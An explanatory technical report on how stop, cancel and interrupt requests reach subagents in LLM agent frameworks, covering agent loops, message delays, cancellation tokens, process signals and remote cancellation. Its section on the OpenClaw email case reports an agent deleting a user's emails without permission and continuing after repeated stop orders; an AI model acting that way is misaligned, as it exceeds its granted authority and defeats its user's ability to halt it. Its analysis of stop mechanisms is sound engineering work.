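# How interrupts reach subagents in current language-model agent frameworks

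## What is a subagent, and what can "stop" mean?

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by an ordinary computer program called the runtime. The model only produces text. The runtime reads that text, carries out the actions it specifies (searching the web, editing a file, running a test) and feeds the results back to the model until the task is complete. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and give them parts of the task. The agent that talks to the user and starts the subagents is the orchestrator, though some products call it the supervisor, lead, parent or main agent.

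Users often want to halt an agent partway through because they have changed their minds or spotted a mistake. A stop button has only one thing to act on when there is a single agent, but when an orchestrator runs several subagents, some of them perhaps on other machines, a stop may end all the work or only the part the user can see, depending on the product. The terms "stop", "cancel" and "interrupt" also refer to requests with quite different effects, sometimes within one product.

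### The agent loop

The loop rests on a division of labour, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models (as of 24 November 2026), puts bluntly: "The model never runs anything on its own." The runtime sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model replies with a finished answer or with one or more tool calls, which are pieces of structured text that name a tool and fill in its arguments. The runtime executes those calls, appends the reply and the results to the conversation history, and sends the whole history back to the model in a new request. In outline:

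```python
def run_agent(history, tools):
    while True:
        reply = call_model(history, tools)
        history.append(reply)
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
        results = execute_in_parallel(reply.tool_calls)
        history.extend(results)
```

A step is one pass through this loop, consisting of a model call and the tool calls it produced. A run is all the steps from the start of a task to its end. Many products use the word "turn" instead, but its meaning varies. OpenAI's *Running agents* (as of 22 November 2026), a guide to the company's library for building agents, equates a turn with a whole run, but also lists a "max-turn" limit among the ways a run can fail, which only makes sense if a turn is smaller than a run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a turn can hold several steps.

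The model has finished its reply and is idle while the tools run. The runtime holds the history and executes the tool calls. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) calls this surrounding loop and logic the harness, which all versions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex share. The harness is the program that can carry out a stop. A model can contribute to a stop only by writing a tool call that requests one.

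Even without subagents, the runtime's reach is limited. Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request can set off several searches there before the user's program receives any response.

### How a subagent starts

A tool can be any function, and a function can itself run the loop:

```python
def research(task):
    return run_agent([task], search_tools)
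```

When the orchestrating model calls `research`, the runtime starts a second loop with its own history, tools and model calls. The inner loop's final text goes into the orchestrator's history as an ordinary tool result. LangChain's *Subagents* (as of 31 May 2026) describes this as the core mechanism. The company publishes LangGraph and Deep Agents, two widely used frameworks for building agents.

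Developers mostly use subagents to keep the orchestrator's history short. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (as of 23 November 2026) recommends a subagent in Claude Code when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results or logs that nobody will need again. The subagent reads this material in its own history and returns a summary. If a stop comes before the subagent returns, its partial findings are in a history that the orchestrating model has not received.

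In a handoff, by contrast, one agent replaces another, so there is no parent waiting for a child. In the loop OpenAI describes, a model can hand the conversation to another specialist, and the runtime then switches to that agent and continues.

### Inline, background and remote subagents

The `research` function above produces an inline subagent, which runs as a single tool call while the orchestrator waits. The loop requires this wait because the runtime cannot make the next model call until it has the results of the last one. LangChain's *Running Subagents in the Background* (16 April 2026) points out that if an inline subagent takes an hour, the user waits an hour to hear from the orchestrator again.

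Several inline subagents can nevertheless run at the same time. Many models write several tool calls in one response, and LangChain's own documentation says the runtime executes these in parallel. This contradicts the April post, which claims that inline subagents cannot run concurrently. LangChain's *Async subagents* (as of 23 November 2026) describes them more exactly as "parallel but blocking": the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest one.

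The orchestrator doesn't wait for a background subagent to finish. The tool call that starts the subagent immediately returns a task ID, which can be used to look up the task later, and the orchestrator's loop continues. Deep Agents gives the orchestrating model five tools, for starting a task, checking it, sending it new instructions, cancelling it and listing all tasks. Docker's *Background Agents Tool* distinguishes `transfer_task`, which blocks until the subagent finishes, from `run_background_agent`, which returns a task ID.

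Whether a subagent runs inline or in the background depends on the product's defaults. At the end of May 2026, LangChain's basic pattern ran subagent calls inline by default. By 23 November 2026, Claude Code defaulted to the background for subagents that the model started from the main conversation, and in an interactive session the user had to change a setting before the orchestrator could wait for one. In Claude Code, the user can also press Ctrl+B to move a subagent to the background while the orchestrator is waiting on it.

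"Remote" refers only to where the subagent runs. A remote subagent runs in another process or on another server, and the orchestrator's runtime reaches it over a protocol, an agreed format for messages between programs. Background subagents in Deep Agents can be local or remote. If the developer gives no address, the runtime reaches the subagent through function calls inside the same process. If the developer gives an address, the same calls go over the network. A user who kills the program on a laptop also ends every loop inside that program, but a loop on a remote server runs in a separate process and does not end just because the laptop's process did.

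### Three subagents and a stop request

Suppose a developer asks an orchestrator to prepare a software release. The orchestrator starts subagent C in the background on another server to review the outside code the project depends on. In a later step, the orchestrating model writes two tool calls together, and the runtime starts subagent A, which drafts the release notes, and subagent B, which tests the software. A and B both run inline, so the orchestrator waits for them. While it is waiting, the developer asks for a stop.

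| Subagent | How it runs | What it is doing | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inline | Writing its final text | 20 seconds, then it returns |
| B | Inline | Running a test command | 6 minutes of testing, then 20 seconds of writing |
| C | Background, on another server | Reviewing outside code | 30 minutes |

The example assumes that B's runtime lets the test command finish before B continues. In Claude Code, however, an unfinished command usually moves to the background after a time limit, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode* (as of 25 November 2026), so B could continue before the tests were done.

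### Four requests that share a name

What should happen to B's test command? That depends on which of four things the developer meant.

Termination ends the work at once, with no chance to clean up. The test process cannot delete its temporary files or report the tests that had already passed. Cooperative cancellation is a request that running code acts on when it next checks for one. B's code can therefore close its files first, but code that never checks will never stop this way. Product wording is a poor guide to which one a user gets. The shortcut table in Anthropic's *Interactive mode* (as of 30 May 2026) lists a key combination to "kill" all background subagents, but the entry does not specify whether they can clean up first.

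A pause stops the work but saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, so that the work can continue later. OpenAI's library pauses a run when a tool call needs a person's approval, and calls the pending requests "interruptions". Once the person has answered, the program resumes the same run from its saved state. A cancellation can also amount to a pause, because OpenAI lets a program resume a turn after cancelling its output stream midway, provided that the program kept the state.

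A steering message gives a new instruction, such as "skip the slow tests", to an agent that is still working, but does not stop anything by itself. The interface in OpenAI's *Codex App Server* has separate commands for steering and cancellation. `turn/steer` adds the user's text to the turn in progress, and `turn/interrupt` cancels the turn. Claude Code makes a similar distinction. By late November 2026, a message typed while the agent was working went into a queue and left the turn running, while pressing Esc interrupted the turn.

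Others use one word for both. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests how agents cope when users revise their requests in the middle of long tasks on websites. Its "interruptions" are all steering messages, and the paper reports that even powerful models still had trouble handling them effectively and efficiently. The same difficulty could affect a "stop" sent as a steering message, because a model has to read the text and act on it correctly.

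Deep Agents combines steering with cancellation. When the orchestrator sends new instructions to a busy background subagent, the default setting, `"interrupt"`, cancels the current run and starts another with the full history plus the new instructions. Since version 0.7.30, developers can instead choose `"enqueue"`, a beta feature that holds the instructions until the current run ends.

Usage differs most over the word "interrupt" itself. In LangGraph, it is a function that the developer calls in the agent's own code, typically before a risky action such as a payment. According to LangChain's *Interrupts* (as of 23 October 2026), calling it saves the state and leaves the agent waiting indefinitely for an answer. The program triggers this pause at a point chosen in advance, whereas in a coding assistant the user interrupts by pressing a key at an unplanned moment. Anthropic describes Esc as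 "Interrupt Claude", which stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. Cognition's *Keyboard shortcuts*, for the command-line version of its coding agent Devin, lists Ctrl+C or Esc as "Cancel / interrupt the agent". A developer who wants to build a stop button and looks up "interrupt" in LangGraph's documentation will instead find out how to make an agent wait for a person.

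### Two routes to a subagent

A stop request has to reach the subagent. In a runtime stop, the program carries out the stop without going through any model. *Sema Code* (2026) describes this kind of design for a coding agent. Its subagents share no history or tool results with the main agent, only an abort controller, an object that lets one part of a program signal others to stop. One signal is meant to halt the whole tree of agents. This is the designers' account of their own system, so it is better evidence of what they intended than of how reliably it works. Claude Code's kill shortcut is also a runtime stop, and so is its `/tasks` command, which lists everything running in the background of a session and lets the user stop each item, according to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* (as of 22 September 2026).

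Unlike other stops, a relayed stop reaches the subagent only if the orchestrating model passes it on. Deep Agents supports relayed stops for background subagents. When the user types a request to stop the review, the runtime adds the message to the orchestrator's history and calls the model. If the model interprets the message as applying to C, it writes a call to `cancel_async_task` with C's task ID, and the runtime sends the cancellation to C's server.

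A and B have no such tool. Deep Agents has no way to cancel an inline subagent without also stopping the orchestrator, as LangChain notes in its comparison of the two kinds of subagent. C has one, but the orchestrating model can't use it until the runtime calls the model again, and the runtime is still waiting for A and B.

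## Why does a running agent read new messages only between steps?

A message, such as a typed "stop", can influence a model only once it is part of the model's input. The runtime fixes that input when it calls the model, so anything the user types later has to wait for the next call. That call can't start until the tools the model has just requested have finished. In the release example, the wait is more than six minutes.

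### One request, one input

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It draws each token from a probability distribution:

$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is everything the runtime sent in the request, and $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$ are the tokens the model has already written in this reply. As the reply grows, $x$ stays the same. Suppose the developer types "stop" when the model has written 400 tokens. The runtime now has the word in memory, but the word is in neither $x$ nor the reply, so it doesn't change the probabilities for token 401. The runtime can add the message only to the $x$ of the next request.

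The formula allows text to be inserted after generation has begun. A program with direct control of the model can halt generation after token 400, append the new words and have the model continue from the longer text. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They could not do it with closed models, because the companies' interfaces did not let them intervene while a model was reasoning. For most agent products, then, the limit comes from the interface, which accepts one input per request and returns one reply.

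### Tool results come first

After the model finishes a reply, the runtime can make a new request, but it first needs the results of any tool calls in that reply. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that the result of a tool call must follow the call in the history with no other message in between. The message containing the results can also include new text from the user, as long as the text comes after the results. A request that breaks this order produces an error. If the model makes several calls at once, the runtime must return a result for each, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*.

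If "stop" arrives while two tools are running, the runtime cannot send the history to the model until both tools return their results. The simplest solution is to queue the message and send it with the results.

The result that the rule requires can be an error, which Anthropic's format marks with the `is_error` field. A runtime could therefore stop a slow tool, return an error in place of its result, and immediately call the model again with the user's message included. If a product waits instead, its designers have chosen to protect the tool's unfinished work. That is often sensible, since a half-finished database change can be worse than a completed but unwanted one.

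### How long a message waits

For a runtime that delivers messages at the end of each step, the delay is

$$D = G + \max(T_1, \dots, T_n)$$

where $G$ is the time the model still needs to finish its current reply and $T_i$ is the time that tool call $i$ still needs. The tools run in parallel, so only the slowest one counts. If the reply contains no tool calls, the second term is zero. For an inline subagent, $T$ is the whole of its remaining run.

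In the release example, the orchestrating model had already written its two tool calls when the developer typed "stop", so $G$ is zero and only the remaining work of A and B counts:

$$D = 0 + \max(20\ \text{s},\ 6\ \text{min}\ 20\ \text{s}) = 6\ \text{min}\ 20\ \text{s}$$

By the time the orchestrating model can read the message, A has drafted the release notes and B has tested the software, so the "stop" can prevent only what the orchestrator would have done next. C still has 23 minutes and 40 seconds of work left, and the stop reaches it by this route only if the orchestrating model relays it.

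$G$ can be long too. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, took more than six minutes on average to solve a problem from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, on their hardware. If a message arrives during that time, the tools haven't started, so each $T$ is the full length of a call that the model may not have written yet.

$T$ may have no upper limit, because a tool can hang or wait for a person's approval. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide to the agent framework Eino (version 0.9.0-alpha.9), warns that an agent stuck in a long tool call or model call may never reach a safe point, a place in the loop where stopping leaves consistent state. Claude Code helps by moving slow commands to the background, so the orchestrator waits only until the time limit and not until the command finishes.

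Some runtimes hold messages for longer than the formula predicts. For example, the `"enqueue"` setting in Deep Agents holds them until the end of the run, which can be many steps away. Even when a runtime delivers a message immediately, $D$ is only the earliest moment the model can read it, and the model has to write another reply to act on it.

### What an abort does instead

An abort doesn't wait for the current step to end. The runtime cancels the request to the model, which stops generation immediately and requires no action from the model. The next section explains how the runtime does this and what happens to tools that are already running.

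The abort leaves nothing in the history to show the model that the user objected, or to what. If the developer wants the agent to change direction, the runtime has to make a new request that contains the developer's explanation. It may have to repair the history first, because an abort during a tool call leaves a call without a result. Wu and colleagues describe aborting, editing the history by hand and starting again as the standard method, but object that it is inefficient and throws away partial work.

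A developer who wants to end the release work should therefore use the stop button, while one who only wants B to skip the slow tests has a reason to type a message. Problems arise when someone types a message to end everything.

### Queues and steering in current products

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* (as of 25 October 2026) describes one way to shorten the wait. The user's program can send a new instruction while the model is still writing, but only with the GPT-6 models and over a network connection that stays open during the response. OpenAI's server confirms that it has queued the instruction, lets the model finish the current output item (such as a message or a tool call), and waits for any tools running on OpenAI's own servers. It then closes the response as incomplete and starts a new one with the instruction in its input.

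This shortens $G$ from the rest of the reply to the rest of one item. The model still reads the instruction only at the start of a new response, and the second term of the formula can stay the same. If the model has called a tool that the user's own program runs, the server holds the instruction until that program returns the result. With an orchestrator built on GPT-6 and A and B as ordinary tool calls, the developer would still wait 6 minutes and 20 seconds. OpenAI states that steering neither undoes earlier actions nor cancels tools that have started. The queue is also tied to the connection, so a waiting instruction may be lost if the network fails.

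Applications have begun to build on this. The *Release notes* (2026) for version 2026.9.2 of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, list support for correcting GPT-6 Astra's work before the model finishes a response, on supported OpenAI connections. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) noted in September that the exact steering mechanism in coding assistants was undisclosed.

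Eino's runtime buffers incoming messages, and at the start of each turn (here, one run of the agent on a batch of messages) a function written by the developer chooses which to process, which to keep and which to drop. A program can also mark a message as urgent. The runtime then cancels the agent at the next safe point, after the current model call or after all the current tool calls, and begins a new turn with the urgent message available. The developer can add a timeout, after which the runtime immediately cancels the agent and any nested subagents.

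With a 5-second timeout, the developer in the release example would wait 5 seconds instead of 6 minutes and 20 seconds. B would lose its tests, and A would lose the release notes 15 seconds before finishing them. A 30-second timeout would let A finish and still spare the developer most of the wait, but a developer who sets the timeout in advance can't know that.

Users also need to know whether the model received their message. OpenAI's first confirmation shows only that the message was queued. In *AI Transport*, Ably's description of its own messaging product, the agent loop checks for unanswered messages after each response. The sender gets back a value called `consumed`, which is false if the run ended before the agent saw the message, so the application can tell the user that the instruction came too late.

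A user may be unable to interrupt an agent if a typed message is the only control left and the runtime doesn't deliver it. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu described typing "please stop previous process" into Google's coding assistant Antigravity while a tool was running. The program held the message, displayed a warning that it had not yet processed the previous input, and offered no working stop button. A reply, which gave 2.1.1 as the latest version of the Antigravity editor, recommended restarting the application or waiting for a 30-second timeout. This is one user's report, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

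### Letting the model continue while tools run

Researchers have studied the limit by taking the formula's two terms separately. Work on the tool term goes back at least to December 2024, when Gim and colleagues published their work on asynchronous function calling. Yakushev and colleagues place it among systems that let a model keep thinking while it waits for its tools.

Later versions require fewer changes to models and tools. In *Concurrency without Model Changes*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) built AsyncFC, a layer that sits between an existing model and its existing tools. The model works with "futures", symbols that stand for results that do not exist yet, and continues writing while the tools run. On coding tasks, this made the whole process 1.4 times as fast without reducing accuracy. They built AsyncFC for speed and measured time to completion, not the delay before a user's message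 reaches the model. That delay would probably also fall if the model no longer has to wait for the slowest tool.

OpenAI now offers the same idea as a product feature. According to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a developer can mark a tool with `async: true`, and the model then continues without waiting for the result. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the option among that model family's new features. The user's program still has to run the tool and track it. If the release orchestrator called A and B this way, they would behave much like background subagents. The developer's message would no longer have to wait for B, and B would no longer end just because the orchestrator did.

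### Interrupting the model while it writes

The generation term is harder to reduce, because a model that receives new text mid-reasoning must also use it well. Wu and colleagues tested this in October 2025. They recorded a model's complete reasoning on a problem, then cut the recording at points from 10% to 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. Their main results cover three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, on mathematics and programming problems.

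In one condition, the interruption closed the reasoning section and required an immediate answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning the model had completed. But on harder problems, early interruptions sometimes produced answers up to ten times as long as normal, because the models kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they reasoned in code comments.

In a second condition, models received an instruction to hurry. This did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy on hard ones fell by up to 30%, largely because models sometimes stopped reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer.

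The third condition is the closest to a steering message. The researchers altered a problem and then supplied a correction partway through, such as that scores ran from 1 to *y*, not from 0 to *y*. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In many of the failures, the model questioned whether the correction was genuine and went back to the uncorrected version, even though its instructions had warned that corrections might come. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder mathematics and programming sets.

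It is unclear how far this applies to a "stop" message, because the experiments used single problems without tools or subagents, and none of the interruptions told a model to abandon its task. The models were also small by current standards. Still, the results fit InterruptBench's findings on revised requests, and both suggest that delivering a message faster does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

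Some models made for live conversation take in new input while they produce output. *DuplexOmni* (2026) presents a speech model that divides time into 480-millisecond slices. In each slice, the model receives the user's speech from the previous slice and generates the next 480 milliseconds of its own. *D2* (2026) describes a similar cycle of listening and speaking, and notes that longer slices make the model less responsive. Both models still read new input only at the boundaries between slices, but those boundaries are close together. A spoken "stop" would wait about half a second before entering DuplexOmni's input.

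Yakushev and colleagues removed the boundary for ordinary models. As a model writes, its intermediate calculations for earlier tokens are kept in memory and used to compute later ones. Their system, AsyncLLM, splits this memory into blocks and runs several copies of the same model at once. Each copy writes to its own block and can read the others. A new message can therefore enter one block while another copy is reasoning and affect the next token that copy writes, so $x$ in the first formula is no longer fixed.

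The researchers used existing Qwen models without further training and tried the system on live video, video games and computer monitoring. The system requires access to the model's internal memory, which an ordinary request to a closed model does not provide. In the coding agents most people use today, a message still waits at least until the current output item ends.

### The OpenClaw email case

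In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a user's email after she had told it in chat to stop. The user, Summer Yue, is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenClaw was running on a Mac mini in her home, and she was messaging it from her phone. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

The software developer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's account on his weblog and described the screenshot she posted. According to Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands that deleted mail. She then ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails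 and that Yue stopped it by killing all the processes on the machine.

Yue attributed the deletion to compaction, in which the runtime replaces older parts of a long history with a summary so that the history fits into the model's input. Her real inbox was much larger than the one she had tested, and she said the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, which would explain why it started deleting without permission. She was unsure about part of the cause, however. She had earlier removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed something.

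Three later orders had no effect, which compaction does not explain. One likely reason is that OpenClaw's runtime did not recognise them as commands. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw. A runtime that recognises the word can stop the agent without calling the model. None of the messages in the screenshot contained only that word.

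The project's next release notes, for version 2026.2.24-beta.1, list "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as new messages that trigger a stop (OpenClaw, 2026). These match two of Yue's three orders. The runtime still required the phrase to be the whole message, so a stop phrase inside a longer sentence would still reach the model as ordinary text.

It is unknown what happened to her orders after the runtime treated them as ordinary text. They may have waited in a queue until the run ended. One of the agent's commands included a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old, and if that loop ran as a single tool call, the delay could have been long. But the agent ran several commands, so the model may well have received the orders between steps and carried on anyway. The agent's later apology doesn't settle which happened, because a model can write a plausible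 apology from the conversation history in either case. A record of what OpenClaw sent to the model between 6:00 and 6:03 could settle it, but the screenshot shows only the chat.

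## How does a stop signal travel down to the work in progress?

A runtime stop starts as a function call inside the program that runs the orchestrator. In the release example, the work it has to end runs outside that program. A's model is generating text on a model company's servers, B's test command is a separate process on the developer's computer, and C is on another machine. No single signal reaches all three, so a programmer has to build a different mechanism for each.

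### Cancellation tokens and abort signals

Within one program, a stop signal usually travels through a cancellation token, an object that holds a true-or-false value. The runtime creates the token when a run starts and gives it to every part of the program working on that run. A stop sets the value to true, and each part stops when it next checks the token. In *adk-rs 0.6.0* (docs.rs), a Rust port of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), agents check a single shared token between model calls and between subagents. Microsoft's agent framework, AutoGen, also uses a token.

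Adding one to the agent loop takes only a few lines:

```python
def run_agent(history, tools, token):
    while not token.cancelled:
        reply = call_model(history, tools, token)
        history.append(reply)
        if token.cancelled:
            return None
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
        results = execute_in_parallel(reply.tool_calls, token)
        history.extend(results)
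```

If a stop only sets a flag, a program waiting inside `call_model` can't check the flag, so the stop takes effect only after the model has finished. Many cancellation tokens therefore also wake waiting code. *Module interrupt* on docs.rs documents a token of this kind. The model caller, tool executor and network client share one token per user query, so a single press of Esc cancels the whole operation.

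The JavaScript equivalent is the abort signal, which an abort controller switches on. Google's *Cancel agent runs* traces one through the TypeScript version of ADK (1.0.0). The user's program passes the signal to the runner, the part of ADK that starts the agent. From there it goes to the library that calls Google's Gemini models, where an abort closes the network request in progress. If the agent has called a subagent as a tool, ADK passes the signal to the subagent's own runner, and the same steps repeat. For tools that the agent reaches over MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to outside tools, ADK passes the signal to the MCP client.

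This is enough to stop A. The abort closes A's model request, and because ADK discards undelivered output, the developer loses the release notes 20 seconds before A would have finished them.

ADK makes the signal available to tools that developers write themselves, but the tool's own code has to check it, or the tool will keep running after the user cancels. Google's example is a tool that processes a list of items. It checks the signal before each item and, if the user has cancelled, returns the number of items it has already processed. Strands Agents, another TypeScript framework, works the same way. According to its April release notes, *v1.0.0-rc.3* (2026), the framework checks for cancellation between pieces of the model's output and before each tool call, but it never forcibly interrupts a tool that has started.

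### Cancelling a waiting task in Python

Python's `asyncio` library can cancel work without a flag. It runs many tasks in one program by switching to another task whenever one has to wait, for example for a network reply. Calling `task.cancel()` raises an exception called `CancelledError` at the line where the task is waiting. The exception then passes up through the chain of function calls, and each function can close its files or connections.

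AgentScope 2.0.7 uses this exception to stop agents, according to its *Interrupt Agent* guide. The user's program runs the agent as a task and cancels the task, which ends the current step at whatever point it has reached. Developers don't have to write explicit checks, because Python can stop the agent wherever it waits.

The method still depends on how the runtime started each subagent. If the orchestrator waits for A and B through Python's standard `gather` function, cancelling the orchestrator cancels both. A background subagent that runs as a separate task keeps running because nothing in the orchestrator is waiting for it, so the runtime has to keep a list of such tasks and cancel each one. Python can't raise the exception in code that calculates for a long time without waiting, and a function can catch the exception and continue.

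### Killing a command and its child processes

B's test command is a separate process, so neither a token nor a Python exception reaches it. If the runtime only cancels the code that is waiting for the tests, the tests continue and nobody reads their results.

To end the process, the runtime has to send it a signal through the operating system. On Linux and macOS, `SIGTERM` is a request to exit that gives the process a chance to clean up, which makes it a form of cooperative cancellation. `SIGKILL` is termination, because the process cannot catch or ignore it.

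A test command usually starts other processes, such as a web server to test against. A signal to the command doesn't automatically go to these child processes, which can keep running as orphans after it exits. Operating systems therefore let a program signal a whole process group. A new process joins its parent's group unless the parent puts it in a new one.

core-be (2026), in *fix(executor): propagate Stop All signal to in-flight tool subprocesses*, a proposed code change for a multi-agent product, describes what happens without this step. On 20 May 2026, the company's chief technology officer pressed "Stop All" while an agent was running a command that did nothing but wait for 600 seconds. The display stopped showing a task in progress, but the command ran on for about ten minutes and held up the agent's incoming messages.

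According to the change, the problem is how Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a library for running Claude Code from another program, starts and stops Claude Code. In versions 0.1.58 and 0.1.72, the library started Claude Code in the same process group as the runtime. On closing, it signalled only the Claude Code process, so the shell command that Claude Code had started kept running. The runtime couldn't signal the whole group either, because that would have killed the runtime too. The proposed code puts Claude Code in a new group, sends `SIGTERM` to that group, waits up to 5 seconds and then sends `SIGKILL`. One of its tests uses a command that ignores `SIGTERM`, to check that `SIGKILL` works.

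This probably doesn't explain the incident. The proposal would repair a function that, by its own account, the "Stop All" button never called. The button restarted the agent's container, the isolated environment where it runs, and that should have ended the command too. A reviewer pointed out that the repair would have no effect in production until the button also changed. When the reviewers saw the proposal, it was unmerged and failing its automated tests. Even if something else went wrong that day, its analysis of the library's source code shows how a child process can keep running after a stop.

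The same reviewer compared how the product stops other agents. It sends Codex the `turn/interrupt` command, but the cancel function for an agent called Hermes is empty by design, and the product relies on a time limit. One "Stop All" button can therefore have different effects on the agents it covers.

### Reaching a subagent on another server

The orchestrator's token and process signals don't reach C's server, so C continues its review. To stop C, a program has to send a separate request using C's identifier. OpenHands' *Pause Conversation* documents such a request for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The web address for the request includes the conversation's identifier.

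The runtime must therefore save the identifier when it starts the subagent. Restate, a platform for programs that have to survive crashes, gives an example in which an orchestrator does this for every task. When the user sends a new message, the orchestrator looks up the identifier, cancels the old task, waits for it to clean up, and then starts a replacement. The old task receives the cancellation as an error the next time it waits for Restate. This is again cooperative cancellation, so C would stop promptly only if its code waited for Restate often.

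Erlang, an older programming language, has a built-in way to pass a process's exit on to the processes linked to it. Agent frameworks have to build the equivalent separately for each link.

### Safe points and recursion in Eino

Eino, CloudWeGo's framework, lets the developer choose when a stop takes effect and how far down it goes. Version 0.9 added cancellation and was still in beta on 19 May 2026, according to CloudWeGo's *v0.9.* agentic-runtime*.

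The program receives a cancel function when it starts an agent, and can call it from any part of the code in one of three modes. `CancelImmediate` cancels the agent without waiting for a safe point. `CancelAfterChatModel` lets the current model call finish, which is useful if the program needs the complete reply. `CancelAfterToolCalls` lets the current tool calls finish, so that an action such as a database update isn't left half done. If the program combines the last two modes, the agent stops at whichever safe point comes first.

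CloudWeGo advises developers to always set a timeout for the two modes that wait. If the timeout expires, Eino cancels the agent immediately. The program can then check whether the agent stopped as requested, was cancelled after the timeout, or finished before the cancellation took effect. An application could use this to tell the developer that the release notes were already complete when the stop arrived.

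By default, Eino's cancel function affects only the root agent, which in the example is the orchestrator. A developer creates an inline subagent by wrapping an agent as a tool, as CloudWeGo's *Agent Collaboration* shows. The option `WithRecursive()` passes the cancellation on to such subagents, so they also stop at their own safe points. CloudWeGo advises, "When in doubt, don't add it," but gives no reason. The default has the benefit that a subagent can finish and return a complete result before the orchestrator stops, though the user may wait much longer.

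The table applies Eino's documented rules to the release example, with A and B as wrapped subagents. "Either safe point" combines the two waiting modes.

| Cancellation request | A | B | Orchestrator stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| After tool calls, root only | Finishes the release notes | Finishes the tests and its report | 6 min 20 s |
| Either safe point, recursive | Finishes the release notes | Finishes the tests, writes no report | 6 min |
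| Either safe point, recursive, 30-second timeout | Finishes the release notes | Stops during the tests | 30 s |
| Immediate, recursive | Stops while writing | Stops during the tests | Almost no time |

Recursion alone saves only 20 seconds, because B is in the middle of a six-minute tool call and reaches no safe point until it ends. The timeout saves most of the time. Even when the timeout fires, Eino stops only B's loop, and the test process ends only if the tool's code passes the cancellation on. In Go, the language Eino is written in, the standard way to tie a command to a cancellation kills that command but not the processes it has started.

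Developers who write their own agents for Eino also have to write the cancellation check. CloudWeGo's guide includes a toy agent that waits half a second and repeats its input, and even this agent checks for cancellation while it waits.

The default also varies within Eino. Its `TurnLoop`, which collects incoming messages and runs the agent on them, has its own `Stop` function. The function's immediate and safe-point modes both reach nested subagents without any extra option. But when an urgent message cancels the current turn at a safe point, the cancellation doesn't reach nested subagents unless the developer has set a timeout, which makes the cancellation recursive.

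### Cancellation in Agno and OpenHands

Agno, a Python framework, passes a stop from a team of agents to the member that is working. According to Agno's *Cancelling a Run*, `cancel_run()` only records the intention to cancel. The run stops at its next "cancellation checkpoint", where the code checks for a stop. These checkpoints are not saved copies of the state. An operation already in progress may still finish.

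In the example script in Agno's *Cancel While Member Runs*, a team's leader delegates the writing of a very long essay on the history of AI to a researcher agent. After receiving ten pieces of the researcher's text, the script cancels the team's run, using only the team's identifier. According to Agno, the cancellation reaches the researcher, and the database then holds two cancelled runs, with the researcher's run linked to the team's. This record shows which subagents the stop reached. However, the script cancels while the researcher is producing text, so it does not show what would happen to a member like B that is busy with a long command.

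OpenHands has two kinds of stop. `pause()` takes effect between steps, so a pause requested during a model call has to wait for that call to end. *Add documentation for conversation.interrupt() feature* (2026), an OpenHands draft from March, describes `interrupt()`, which cancels the model call immediately, and recommends it for expensive reasoning tasks and for programs that should respond quickly to Ctrl+C. As of August 2026, the OpenHands reference page for conversations listed `pause()` but not `interrupt()`, so developers should check whether their version includes it.

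For A, the difference is at most 20 seconds. For B, `pause()` would wait until the tests finished. `interrupt()` may not end them any sooner, because the draft describes it only as a way to cancel model calls, and B's model is idle while the tests run.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work. In an example from OpenHands' *Pause and Resume*, an agent starts writing the numbers from 100 down to 1 into a file. The program pauses it after two seconds, tells it to create a different file, and resumes it. By then the agent may have written all, part or none of the first file, and the program doesn't delete what it wrote. In a software project, a half-finished edit can leave code that no longer runs.

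Actions outside the computer are harder to reverse. According to Agno, cancellation doesn't roll back external side effects. If B's tests had rented a temporary database from a cloud company, killing the test process would leave the database running, and the company would keep charging for it. `SIGTERM` gives the tests a chance to delete the database before they exit, but `SIGKILL` doesn't.

The stop can also leave tool calls in the history without results, as it would for A and B. The loop at the start of this section can cause the same problem, because it may exit after it has saved the model's reply but before it has run the tools. The runtime has to fill the gaps before it calls the model again:

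```python
for call in calls_without_results(history):
    history.append(tool_result(
        call.id,
        "Interrupted by the user. Some of the work may be done.",
        is_error=True,
    ))
```

When a user interrupts an agent that has paused to wait for approval or for an outside tool, AgentScope discards the pending request and creates a result for each unanswered tool call, marked as interrupted by the user. OpenHands provides a function, `get_unmatched_actions()`, that finds calls without results.

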